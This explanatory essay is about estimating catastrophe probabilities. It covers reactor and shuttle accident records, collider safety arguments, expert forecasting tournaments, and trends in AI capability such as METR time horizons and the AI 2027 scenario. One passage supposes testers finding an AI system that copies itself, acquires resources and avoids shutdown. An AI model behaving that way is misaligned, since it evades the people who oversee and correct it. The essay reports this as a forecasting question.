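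If Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000 were right, the expected number of accidents in this period would have been 0.76. The chance of three or more, the narrow count, would have been about 4%, which is suggestive evidence against the estimate. The chance of six or more, the broad count, would have been about 1 in 7,000, which is very strong evidence against it. But at 1 in 4,000, the top of his margin of error, the chance of six or more would have been 19%, so even the broad count would not be surprising. The comparison is rough, because Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design.

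Manufacturers have since published much lower figures. Westinghouse put the chance of core damage in its AP1000 reactor at about 1 in 2 million per year, and officials at India's nuclear operator gave 1 in 10 million for a Russian design. Raju calculates that if 1 in 10 million were the rate for reactors generally, as many accidents as have occurred would have been nearly impossible. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the new designs, because it judges them by the record of old ones. Raju tried to allow for this by assuming that safety improved exponentially over time, but still could not reconcile the figures with the record. Sornette and colleagues call the gap between predictions and accidents worrying, but warn against drawing broad conclusions from so few events.

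To get more data, they examined 99 nuclear incidents that killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. The chance that an incident's cost would reach *S* fell roughly in proportion to $1/S^{0.7}$, so a loss ten times as large was about a fifth as likely. Incidents costing more than a billion dollars were about a hundred times as frequent as risk curves from the 1970s predicted. With an exponent below 1, the average loss never stabilizes as the record gets longer, because one new accident can cost more than all the earlier ones combined.

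The incident rate fell by about 70% after Chernobyl, but Sornette and colleagues found no significant change in the proportion of incidents that became very expensive. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings (2015)* also reports a falling rate, and finds that the reforms after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did not remove the risk of extreme losses. It was too early to judge the reforms after Fukushima. One assessment cited in Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* found that Fukushima raised the estimated near-term risk by as much as safety improvements had lowered it over the previous 30 years.

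### Two losses in 135 shuttle flights

The Space Shuttle flew 24 times before the *Challenger* disaster without losing a crew. From that record, the exact 95% upper bound on the chance of losing a crew is about 12% per flight, and Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 3.8%. Neither figure could settle the dispute between NASA's engineers, who put the chance at 1 in 100, and its managers, who put it at 1 in 100,000. Twenty-four safe flights had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right and were almost certain if the managers were right, so the record favoured the managers' estimate by a ratio of only about 1.3 to 1.

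The loss of *Challenger* on the next flight was a thousand times as likely at the engineers' figure as at the managers'. One accident outweighed everything the safe flights had seemed to show. (There had been warnings short of an accident. Feynman found that seals in the booster rockets had eroded on earlier flights, and that NASA had taken their survival as a sign of safety.)

Even with the final record of two losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 68, the 95% range for the risk per flight is about 0.2% to 5%. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 is well inside that range. The range also assumes that every flight had the same risk. Hamlin found that the risk fell over the years, so 1 in 68 is probably too low for the early flights and too high for the last ones.

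### When the argument itself is wrong

Some feared disasters have never happened in any form. Before the large particle colliders at Brookhaven in the United States and CERN near Geneva started operating, critics worried that they might create a black hole or a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists calculated that the chance was tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)* reports that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$.

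Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a mistake then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the overall chance of disaster. The case where the argument is right adds only about one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

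A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake is a reasonable assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physicists have also made mistakes when the stakes were high. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In the collider debate, one influential analysis put the risk from the Brookhaven collider below two in a billion per year, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

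If a risk estimate close to zero is wrong, the true risk can be much higher than the estimate but only slightly lower. Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism for catastrophe, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world as dropping it.

The correction's weakest point is the value it uses for $P(X \mid \text{not } A)$, the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what this value should be. If it is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the corrected estimate in the example is about two in a billion, only double the original. So the formula is better at showing that a tiny probability is unproven than at supplying a replacement.

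A second, independent argument can make a safety conclusion more reliable. Mangano and the physicist Steven Giddings gave several reasons why CERN's collider was safe. Any black holes it made should evaporate. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar ones that stopped inside the Earth without harming it. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be 1 in a million. But like the two pumps, the arguments may share a weakness, such as a mistaken theory of gravity.

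### Disasters that leave nobody to count them

Cosmic rays have struck the Earth for billions of years, often with more energy than any machine can produce, and the Earth's survival was part of the case that the colliders were safe. But people could only have observed survival, because nobody would be here to record the Earth's destruction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom call this gap in the record an anthropic shadow.

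Suppose a catastrophe strikes half of 1,000 inhabited planets, and intelligent life survives it, or evolves later, on only a tenth of the planets it strikes. Observers then exist on 500 undamaged planets and 50 damaged ones. Only 9% of the planets with observers have the catastrophe in their past, although it struck 50% of all the planets. Observers who estimated the risk from their own history would put it at less than a fifth of its true value. If intelligent life never survived the catastrophe or evolved after it, no observers would find one in their past, however high the true risk.

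This bias affects estimates for disasters that would leave no one to observe them, but not counts of reactor meltdowns or shuttle losses, which people lived to record. For strange matter or a black hole, the survival of the Moon and distant stars is better evidence than the survival of the Earth, because people could have noticed the loss of the Moon or a star. According to Ord and colleagues, the Brookhaven collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that its safety case had overlooked this bias. They corrected for it using a model of when planets form and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which supported Brookhaven's conclusion despite the flaw in its published argument.

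### When the technology changes

Rasmussen's team warned against multiplying its estimate by 1,000 to forecast the risk from 1,000 reactors in the year 2000, because the reactors built in the meantime would be different. The team expected them to be safer, as newer cars and aircraft had been. When a technology is gaining new abilities, newer versions will not necessarily be safer.

When a system changes, fewer of its past runs are comparable to future ones. Suppose a system has run 300 times without a disaster, but only the last 20 runs used the current version. If all 300 runs count, the 95% upper bound on the chance of disaster per run is 1%. If only the last 20 count, it is about 14%. If new versions are frequent, there may never be enough comparable runs for a useful bound. Older runs still provide some information, but deciding how much requires judging which changes matter.

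As a technology changes, it can also fail in new ways that are missing from the trees. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that classical risk assessment requires analysts to identify most failures in advance, which they cannot do for general-purpose AI. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. This habit can mislead engineers even when a technology is familiar. The 1975 study, for example, treated tsunamis as a negligible risk because designers had to allow for the largest waves they expected.

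Some parts carry over from one version to the next, so engineers can keep counting their failures. For the rest, someone has to estimate the probability by judgment, as Rasmussen's team did for many steps in its trees. The Lewis panel accepted this where the engineers had experience of similar events, and compared them to racing handicappers, whose odds match the results well over many races. It advised extra caution where nobody had any experience.

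## Asking experts and forecasters for probabilities

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for collecting and combining specialists' probability judgments. Forecasting a catastrophe from AI requires judgment at almost every step, so it matters a good deal whom the organisers ask and how they word the question.

### From a question to a number

The organisers first define the event and set a deadline. Ezra Karger, an economist, helped run a large tournament on threats to humanity. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he said that earlier estimates of AI risk had used definitions ranging from people finding AI annoying to AI causing human extinction. His team spent about six months writing its own definitions.

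Next the organisers choose a panel and collect each member's estimate privately, before anyone can defer to a famous colleague. The members then see one another's estimates and reasons, and answer again. In a Delphi study they do this anonymously over several rounds. The extra rounds can remove disagreements caused by misreading a definition and leave the genuine ones, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026).

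Finally the organisers combine the answers. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The median, or middle answer, is 1%. The mean is 7.3%, most of which comes from one person. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, turns each probability $p_i$ into odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back:

$$o=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n},\qquad p=\frac{o}{1+o}$$

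This gives 1.6%. The methods also respond differently when one person's answer changes:

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 30% | 1% | 7.3% | 1.6% |
| Highest answer raised to 60% | 1% | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| Lowest answer cut to 1 in a million | 1% | 7.3% | 0.4% |

The mean depends mostly on the most worried expert, while one very confident optimist can greatly lower the geometric mean, and a single answer of zero would make it zero. The median doesn't depend on how extreme either expert's answer is, even if one of them is the only person on the panel who knows something important. Someone who thought exactly one of the five experts was right, and had no idea which, should use the mean.

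Combining forecasts usually makes them more accurate. In Karger's tournament, the median forecast beat individual participants by about one standard deviation on questions that have since been settled, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But combining works by cancelling errors that point in different directions, so none of the three methods removes an error that the whole panel shares.

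### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The tournament had 59 questions, many about events in the next few years.

The organisers did not ask about a catastrophe caused by climate change, because the harm would come too slowly to meet the five-year definition. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity over fifty years, for example, would not have counted. Their funders worried about spreading dangerous information, so the organisers also left catastrophic pandemics out of the main tournament and asked about them in a separate survey afterwards.

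Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and revised their answers. In the third stage the organisers merged expert teams with superforecaster teams, and in the fourth each team read other teams' forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*.

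The organisers paid for accuracy on the short-term questions using a scoring rule, a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is known. They also gave prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful. Neither payment rewards accuracy about the year 2100, so for questions about that year they used reciprocal scoring, which *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposes for outcomes that nobody can check in time. Each participant predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and earned more for closer predictions. The hope is that people who can't see the others' answers will do best by thinking hard about the question itself.

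There is some evidence that paying people to predict superforecasters' answers improves their forecasts. Karger described an experiment in which 1,500 members of the public answered short-term questions. Those paid this way did about as well as those paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. But the tournament's headline figures are mainly the participants' own beliefs, for which nobody paid them.

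These are the median estimates for 2100, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and from a summary that Hadshar wrote with the organisers:

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
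| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The experts in the rows for AI and nuclear war are specialists in those subjects, and they thought extinction from each cause seven or eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The two groups agreed on natural causes, which Karger takes as evidence that experts don't exaggerate every small risk. That seems right, but both groups could start from the same astronomical and geological records, so their agreement is little evidence of how well either group judges a risk that has no such records.

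The samples may be biased in more than one direction. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample, drawn from about 500 people who applied. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. He also suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy to take part. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the risks were not real.

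### Four months of argument

On extinction caused by AI, the experts' median fell from 6% to 3% during the tournament and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap thus shrank by more than half in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still eight times as high, compared with twelve times at the start. Karger puts little weight on even this much convergence, because participants influenced one another and were all reading the same news. About half the experts dropped out along the way, which makes the change harder still to interpret. (He doubts that those who left would have moved much.)

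Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if participants weighed evidence methodically, but less so if people look for support for what they already believe when they run little risk of being embarrassed by events. Consistent with the second explanation, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

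Some participants blamed the format. One described waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous participants, by which time the original reasoning was forgotten. A later project by the institute tested this explanation with 22 people in two groups. One group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the other put it at about 0.1%. After spending 50 to 100 hours on the subject, they largely understood each other's arguments but had barely changed their estimates.

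The researchers also asked how each group would revise its forecast if particular things happened by 2030. The answer to the most informative question they found would, on average, narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point. Both groups would revise their forecasts if independent testers found that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said they would go from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave such a finding only about a 1% chance.

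Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The worried group put the chance of extinction or some similarly bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. But the disagreement about timing still matters a lot for a government deciding what to do this decade.

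The tournament closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, and AI has improved enormously since. When the organisers went back to a few participants in May 2023, most kept their original forecasts. Karger gives this kind of technological change as a reason to trust specialists, since superforecasters earned their reputation on ordinary political questions in ordinary times. The tournament's results so far don't support this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the questions settled by mid-2025.

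### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 people about 24 kinds of AI risk, in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, panel members divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur in the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or less tangible damage on a similar scale, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

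The panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm, assuming no new precautions, was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. When the panel assumed cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

These figures look far more alarming than the tournament's, partly because they include much smaller disasters. The tournament's AI experts gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, which required about 800 million deaths. In the Delphi study, a cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already do more damage than that every year. After the change, a $50 billion loss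 was too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

The choice of average matters here too, because the study reports means and a median would probably have been lower. The panel disagreed most about how much probability to give the extreme outcomes. The 18 risks also can't be added together, because they overlap heavily. An AI-designed virus, for example, could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the risks were independent, a 10% chance of each would make at least one catastrophe about 85% likely, but Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing any such conclusion.

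Panel members needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI risk or governance. The researchers found them through a database of experts, colleagues' recommendations, professional networks and a self-nomination form. Of the 826 people they could track, 163 took part. Members rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

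Recruiting volunteer specialists selects for knowledge, but probably also for worry. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more concerned than other experts, particularly about their own specialities, and that panel members had no record of accurate forecasting. They chose specialists because a generalist would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart. That is a fair reason to trust the panel's ranking of the risks more than its percentages.

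### How wording changes the answer

As part of the tournament, the organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. The graduates' median estimates were 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the experts' figures and the superforecasters'. The organisers then gave the same people a list of unlikely events with their true probabilities, and asked for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI, which made the AI estimate 600,000 times lower than before.

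The follow-up does not separate the effect of the odds from the effect of the examples, because it changed both at once. When the researchers removed the rarest examples, several people picked the lowest remaining number. They may have meant only "very unlikely", in which case neither their percentages nor their odds should go into a calculation.

Examples can also improve an answer rather than distort it, as happened with one person on one question. Karger asked Rodriguez, his interviewer, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the correct figure of around 1 in 50,000.

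As of 2024, the institute had not repeated the test on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on them, because experts already hold considered views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. A commenter replied that even a thousandfold effect would transform the estimates. Prominent people don't necessarily have a good sense of such probabilities either. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

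Surveys of AI researchers have found another wording effect. Researchers asked to name a date tend to expect AI milestones sooner than those asked for a probability. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts asked some researchers for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of reaching some milestone, and others for the chance that it would do so within a fixed number of years. The two versions should agree, because someone who answers "2050" to the first question should answer "50%" when asked about 2050.

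The superforecasters' answers aren't fully consistent either. In a survey after the tournament, their median chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.225%. The same people's median was 1% on the assumption that AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060. If they gave such AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, their overall figure should have been at least half of 1%, or 0.5%. This is only a hint of inconsistency, because the definitions of advanced AI differed and group medians don't have to be consistent in the way one person's probabilities should be. It is still a reason not to put much weight on the second decimal place of 0.38%.

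### Should these numbers inform policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not rely on probabilities of human extinction from AI, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They made the case in 2024 on AI as Normal Technology and republished it in October 2026, adding that newer estimates were no more rigorous. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks specialists about AI progress. They argue that governments owe people a justification before restricting what they do, and that a forecaster can supply one in only three ways.

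A forecaster might support a probability with similar past cases or a tested theory. People have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but these cases don't show whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people could control it. Some researchers use the computing power of the human brain to estimate when advanced AI will arrive, but Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions tenuous, and the method doesn't address control. They found speculation instead of models in the tournament's written explanations, including a story in which AI cools the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kills everyone.

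That leaves the forecaster's track record, but a good record on everyday questions could conceal a habit of greatly exaggerating rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who each predict a different set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scores better under the logarithmic rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It would take about a trillion under the Brier rule, which uses the squared error.

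The numbers are that large partly because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, and only 1% of the questions concern events rarer than 1 in 100. If both answered the same questions, all about such rare events, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. Karger hopes to do something similar by testing people on causes of death with known rates. Such tests could measure, at least in principle, whether people exaggerate small risks. But skill at judging deaths from lightning may not carry over to judging extinction from AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about comparable cases still stands.

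Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also pushes estimates up, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens. They deliberately leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think whoever wants to restrict AI has to justify the number. They want policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader objected that uncertainty also means the risk could be high, and asked why the policies shouldn't have to work in that case too.

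Karger defends publishing the numbers but doesn't claim that they are accurate, and he warns against assuming that the truth lies between the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates. He argues that people who debate AI policy already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them, and that two people who both call a risk "high" may have 2% and 40% in mind. If they write down their numbers, others can see where they disagree and ask why. Central banks have long tracked inflation forecasts for a similar reason, although inflation forecasters find out within a year or two whether they were right.

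A further argument is that a government can't avoid the question by refusing to name a probability. Suppose a safeguard costs *C* and would remove a share *r* of the risk of a catastrophe whose cost is *L*. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, the safeguard is worth buying only if the probability of the catastrophe is above

$$p^*=\frac{C}{rL}$$

If a safeguard would halve the risk of a catastrophe and cost 0.5% as much as the catastrophe, it breaks even when the catastrophe's probability is 1%. A government that rejects the safeguard as too expensive is acting as though the probability were below 1%, even if nobody says so. This reasoning doesn't establish the actual probability, and a government might reject the safeguard for another reason, such as an objection to restricting people's freedom on disputed evidence.

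The formula does show when a rough estimate is good enough. The tournament's two medians for a catastrophe caused by AI, 2.13% and 12%, are both above the break-even probability of 1%, so either would justify the safeguard. If the safeguard cost five times as much, the break-even probability would be 5%, and only the 12% estimate would justify it. Karger recommends this kind of check, and says people should be less confident in a conclusion that depends on which group is right. The results of *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, for example, change considerably with the choice of group.

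The two sides are closer on this than they first appear. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the tournament for publishing its participants' reasoning, and Karger accepts that officials can do little with a number without an explanation. All three also favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates. The two sides still disagree about what to do when the estimates conflict and the policy is costly. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict the technology, whereas Price puts it on those who want to dismiss the warning.

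## Forecasting how fast a capability will grow

Forecasts of harm from AI depend on when AI will be able to do certain things. In the epidemic study, the forecast probability was higher if AI matched top virologists, so readers also needed to know when that would happen. Forecasters have three main ways to estimate such a date. When a technology has been tested the same way for years, they can extend the trend, which works best over the next year or two. For questions without such data, like AI's effect on jobs, they can poll a standing panel and see how far its members disagree. They can also write a dated scenario, a detailed story of the coming years with figures, which helps when several developments depend on one another.

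### Extending a measured trend

The most widely quoted trend comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. It rates a model by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means how long a human expert would take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR times skilled people on most of its hundred or more tasks, which are mainly in software, and runs each model six times on every task. It then fits a curve for the chance of success, which has the form

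$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the length of task on which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes 80%, and it is much shorter than *h*. For a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026, the two figures were 3 hours 6 minutes and about 16 hours. Neither says how long the model can work alone. (Models usually finish a task several times faster than a person does.)

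If the horizon starts at $H_0$ and doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it is

$$H=H_0\,2^{m/d}$$

In April 2026 the highest 80% horizon on record was 1.5 hours. The forecast for December, eight months later, depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 3.3 hours |
| 4 months | 8 times | 6.0 hours |
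| 3.6 months | 10 times | 7.0 hours |

METR originally estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's 2026 update, puts the more recent growth at about tenfold a year.

On 20 April the Forecasting Research Institute began asking a panel the same question. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, all close to the seven-month trend. METR published the Mythos result on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Even a seven-month doubling time, starting from that result, gives about six hours by December. This one new model raised the forecast about as much as switching from a seven-month to a four-month doubling time.

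METR uses an exponential trend because it fitted the results from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. An S-curve also looks exponential before it levels off, so the good fit doesn't show how long exponential growth will last.

The individual measurements are rough too. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours at 50% success, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that range covers 15 months of progress, so a few high readings in a row could be noise. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that even the enlarged set has relatively few that the newest models can't do. METR now warns that readings above 16 hours are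 unreliable. Other tests have the same problem. Models often reach the ceiling of leading AI tests within two years of the tests' release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND.

Critics also question what the trend measures. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to the artificial tasks and to the small, unrepresentative group of people METR timed. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that success half the time is a low standard, and that results on software tasks are weak evidence of general intelligence.

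The most concrete challenge comes from the writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses data on real work inside two AI companies and finds 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates on METR's scale for models of the same strength are 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a gap of three or four times. If the whole 33-fold gap stayed constant, it would be a delay of five doublings, or 20 months at the faster pace. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work figure grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October 2026, which is a more serious problem for anyone extending the trend.

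### Why 2% to 4% can be a large step

Most tests give a percentage score, which can't keep doubling because it stops at 100%. Scores tend to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. To extend such a curve, a forecaster can turn the score *s* into odds, $s/(1-s)$, and assume that the odds grow by the same factor each year. A single doubling of the odds has these effects:

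| Score before | Score after |
|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 18.2% |
| 50% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 94.7% |

So a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, though it adds only a fifth as many percentage points. Someone who expects scores to rise by the same number of points every year will predict too little progress on any test that AI has only begun to solve.

One example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Extending that rise nine months to September 2026 gives about 70% if the score keeps rising in a straight line, and about 91% if the ratio of right to wrong answers keeps multiplying at the same rate. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated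 it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the actual score was 94%.

The S-curve's advantage depends on the starting point. OpenAI's o3 model had already scored 24% by the end of 2024. If the trend starts there, the straight line gives 53% and the S-curve gives 55%, both far too low.

### Polling a standing panel

A single survey can't show whether forecasters learn from events. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has answered regular surveys since June 2025 and should continue until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel has 339 experts. *Introducing LEAP* divides them into 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

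For most quantities, members give a low, a middle and a high figure. They should expect a one-in-four chance that the result falls below the low figure and the same chance that it exceeds the high one. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the total variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. Experts' professions explained almost none of this variation. Of 408 comparisons between types of expert, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical than people who work in AI.

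In its first wave, in mid-2025, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale invented by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. LEAP repeated the question in its eighth wave, in April and May 2026. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer. These changes are small given that AI had exceeded several of the panel's forecasts in the nine months between, although answers about 2040 should change less than answers about next year.

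The eighth wave also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at nearly all desk work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

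The institute asked experts what share of their panel would choose "rapid" AI progress as the best description of the world in 2030, and they answered 23%. It first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But an expert who was sure that progress would not be rapid would also have answered 23% if they expected that share of colleagues to choose "rapid". Readers pointed this out in comments on *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected the wording.

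### Writing a dated scenario

A scenario with dates makes many connected predictions, so its writers can check whether events are following the predicted path and how fast. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published one called AI 2027, in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own programming and research and then develops superintelligent AI during 2027. Todd notes that the writers chose the course they thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast.

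The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares how far each measure had moved with how far the scenario predicted it would. The group judged that by February 2026 progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of the scenario was taking about 18 months. Averaging the individual predictions gave a higher figure, 75%, because 7 of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Progress on time horizons was at 66% of the pace shown on the group's original graph, but that graph contained an error, and progress was at 104% of the pace the group's model had actually implied.

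In August 2026 the group raised its overall estimate to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It had expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by then, which had not happened. It said its biggest error was predicting that public attention to AI would rise, since the survey it had chosen to measure this showed no increase. In 2025, several forecasters at the firm FutureSearch had thought the whole scenario too fast because of research bottlenecks and likely government intervention. A year later, FutureSearch found many of the scenario's predictions "scarily close" to reality.

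The scenario's most important prediction was that AI would speed up AI research, to 1.9 times the normal rate by the end of 2026. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports what METR found when it examined this inside Anthropic. By October 2026 the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with wide uncertainty. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment. Naam cites two economists who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up, but METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain much of it.

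The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that this is several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. He was surprised that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

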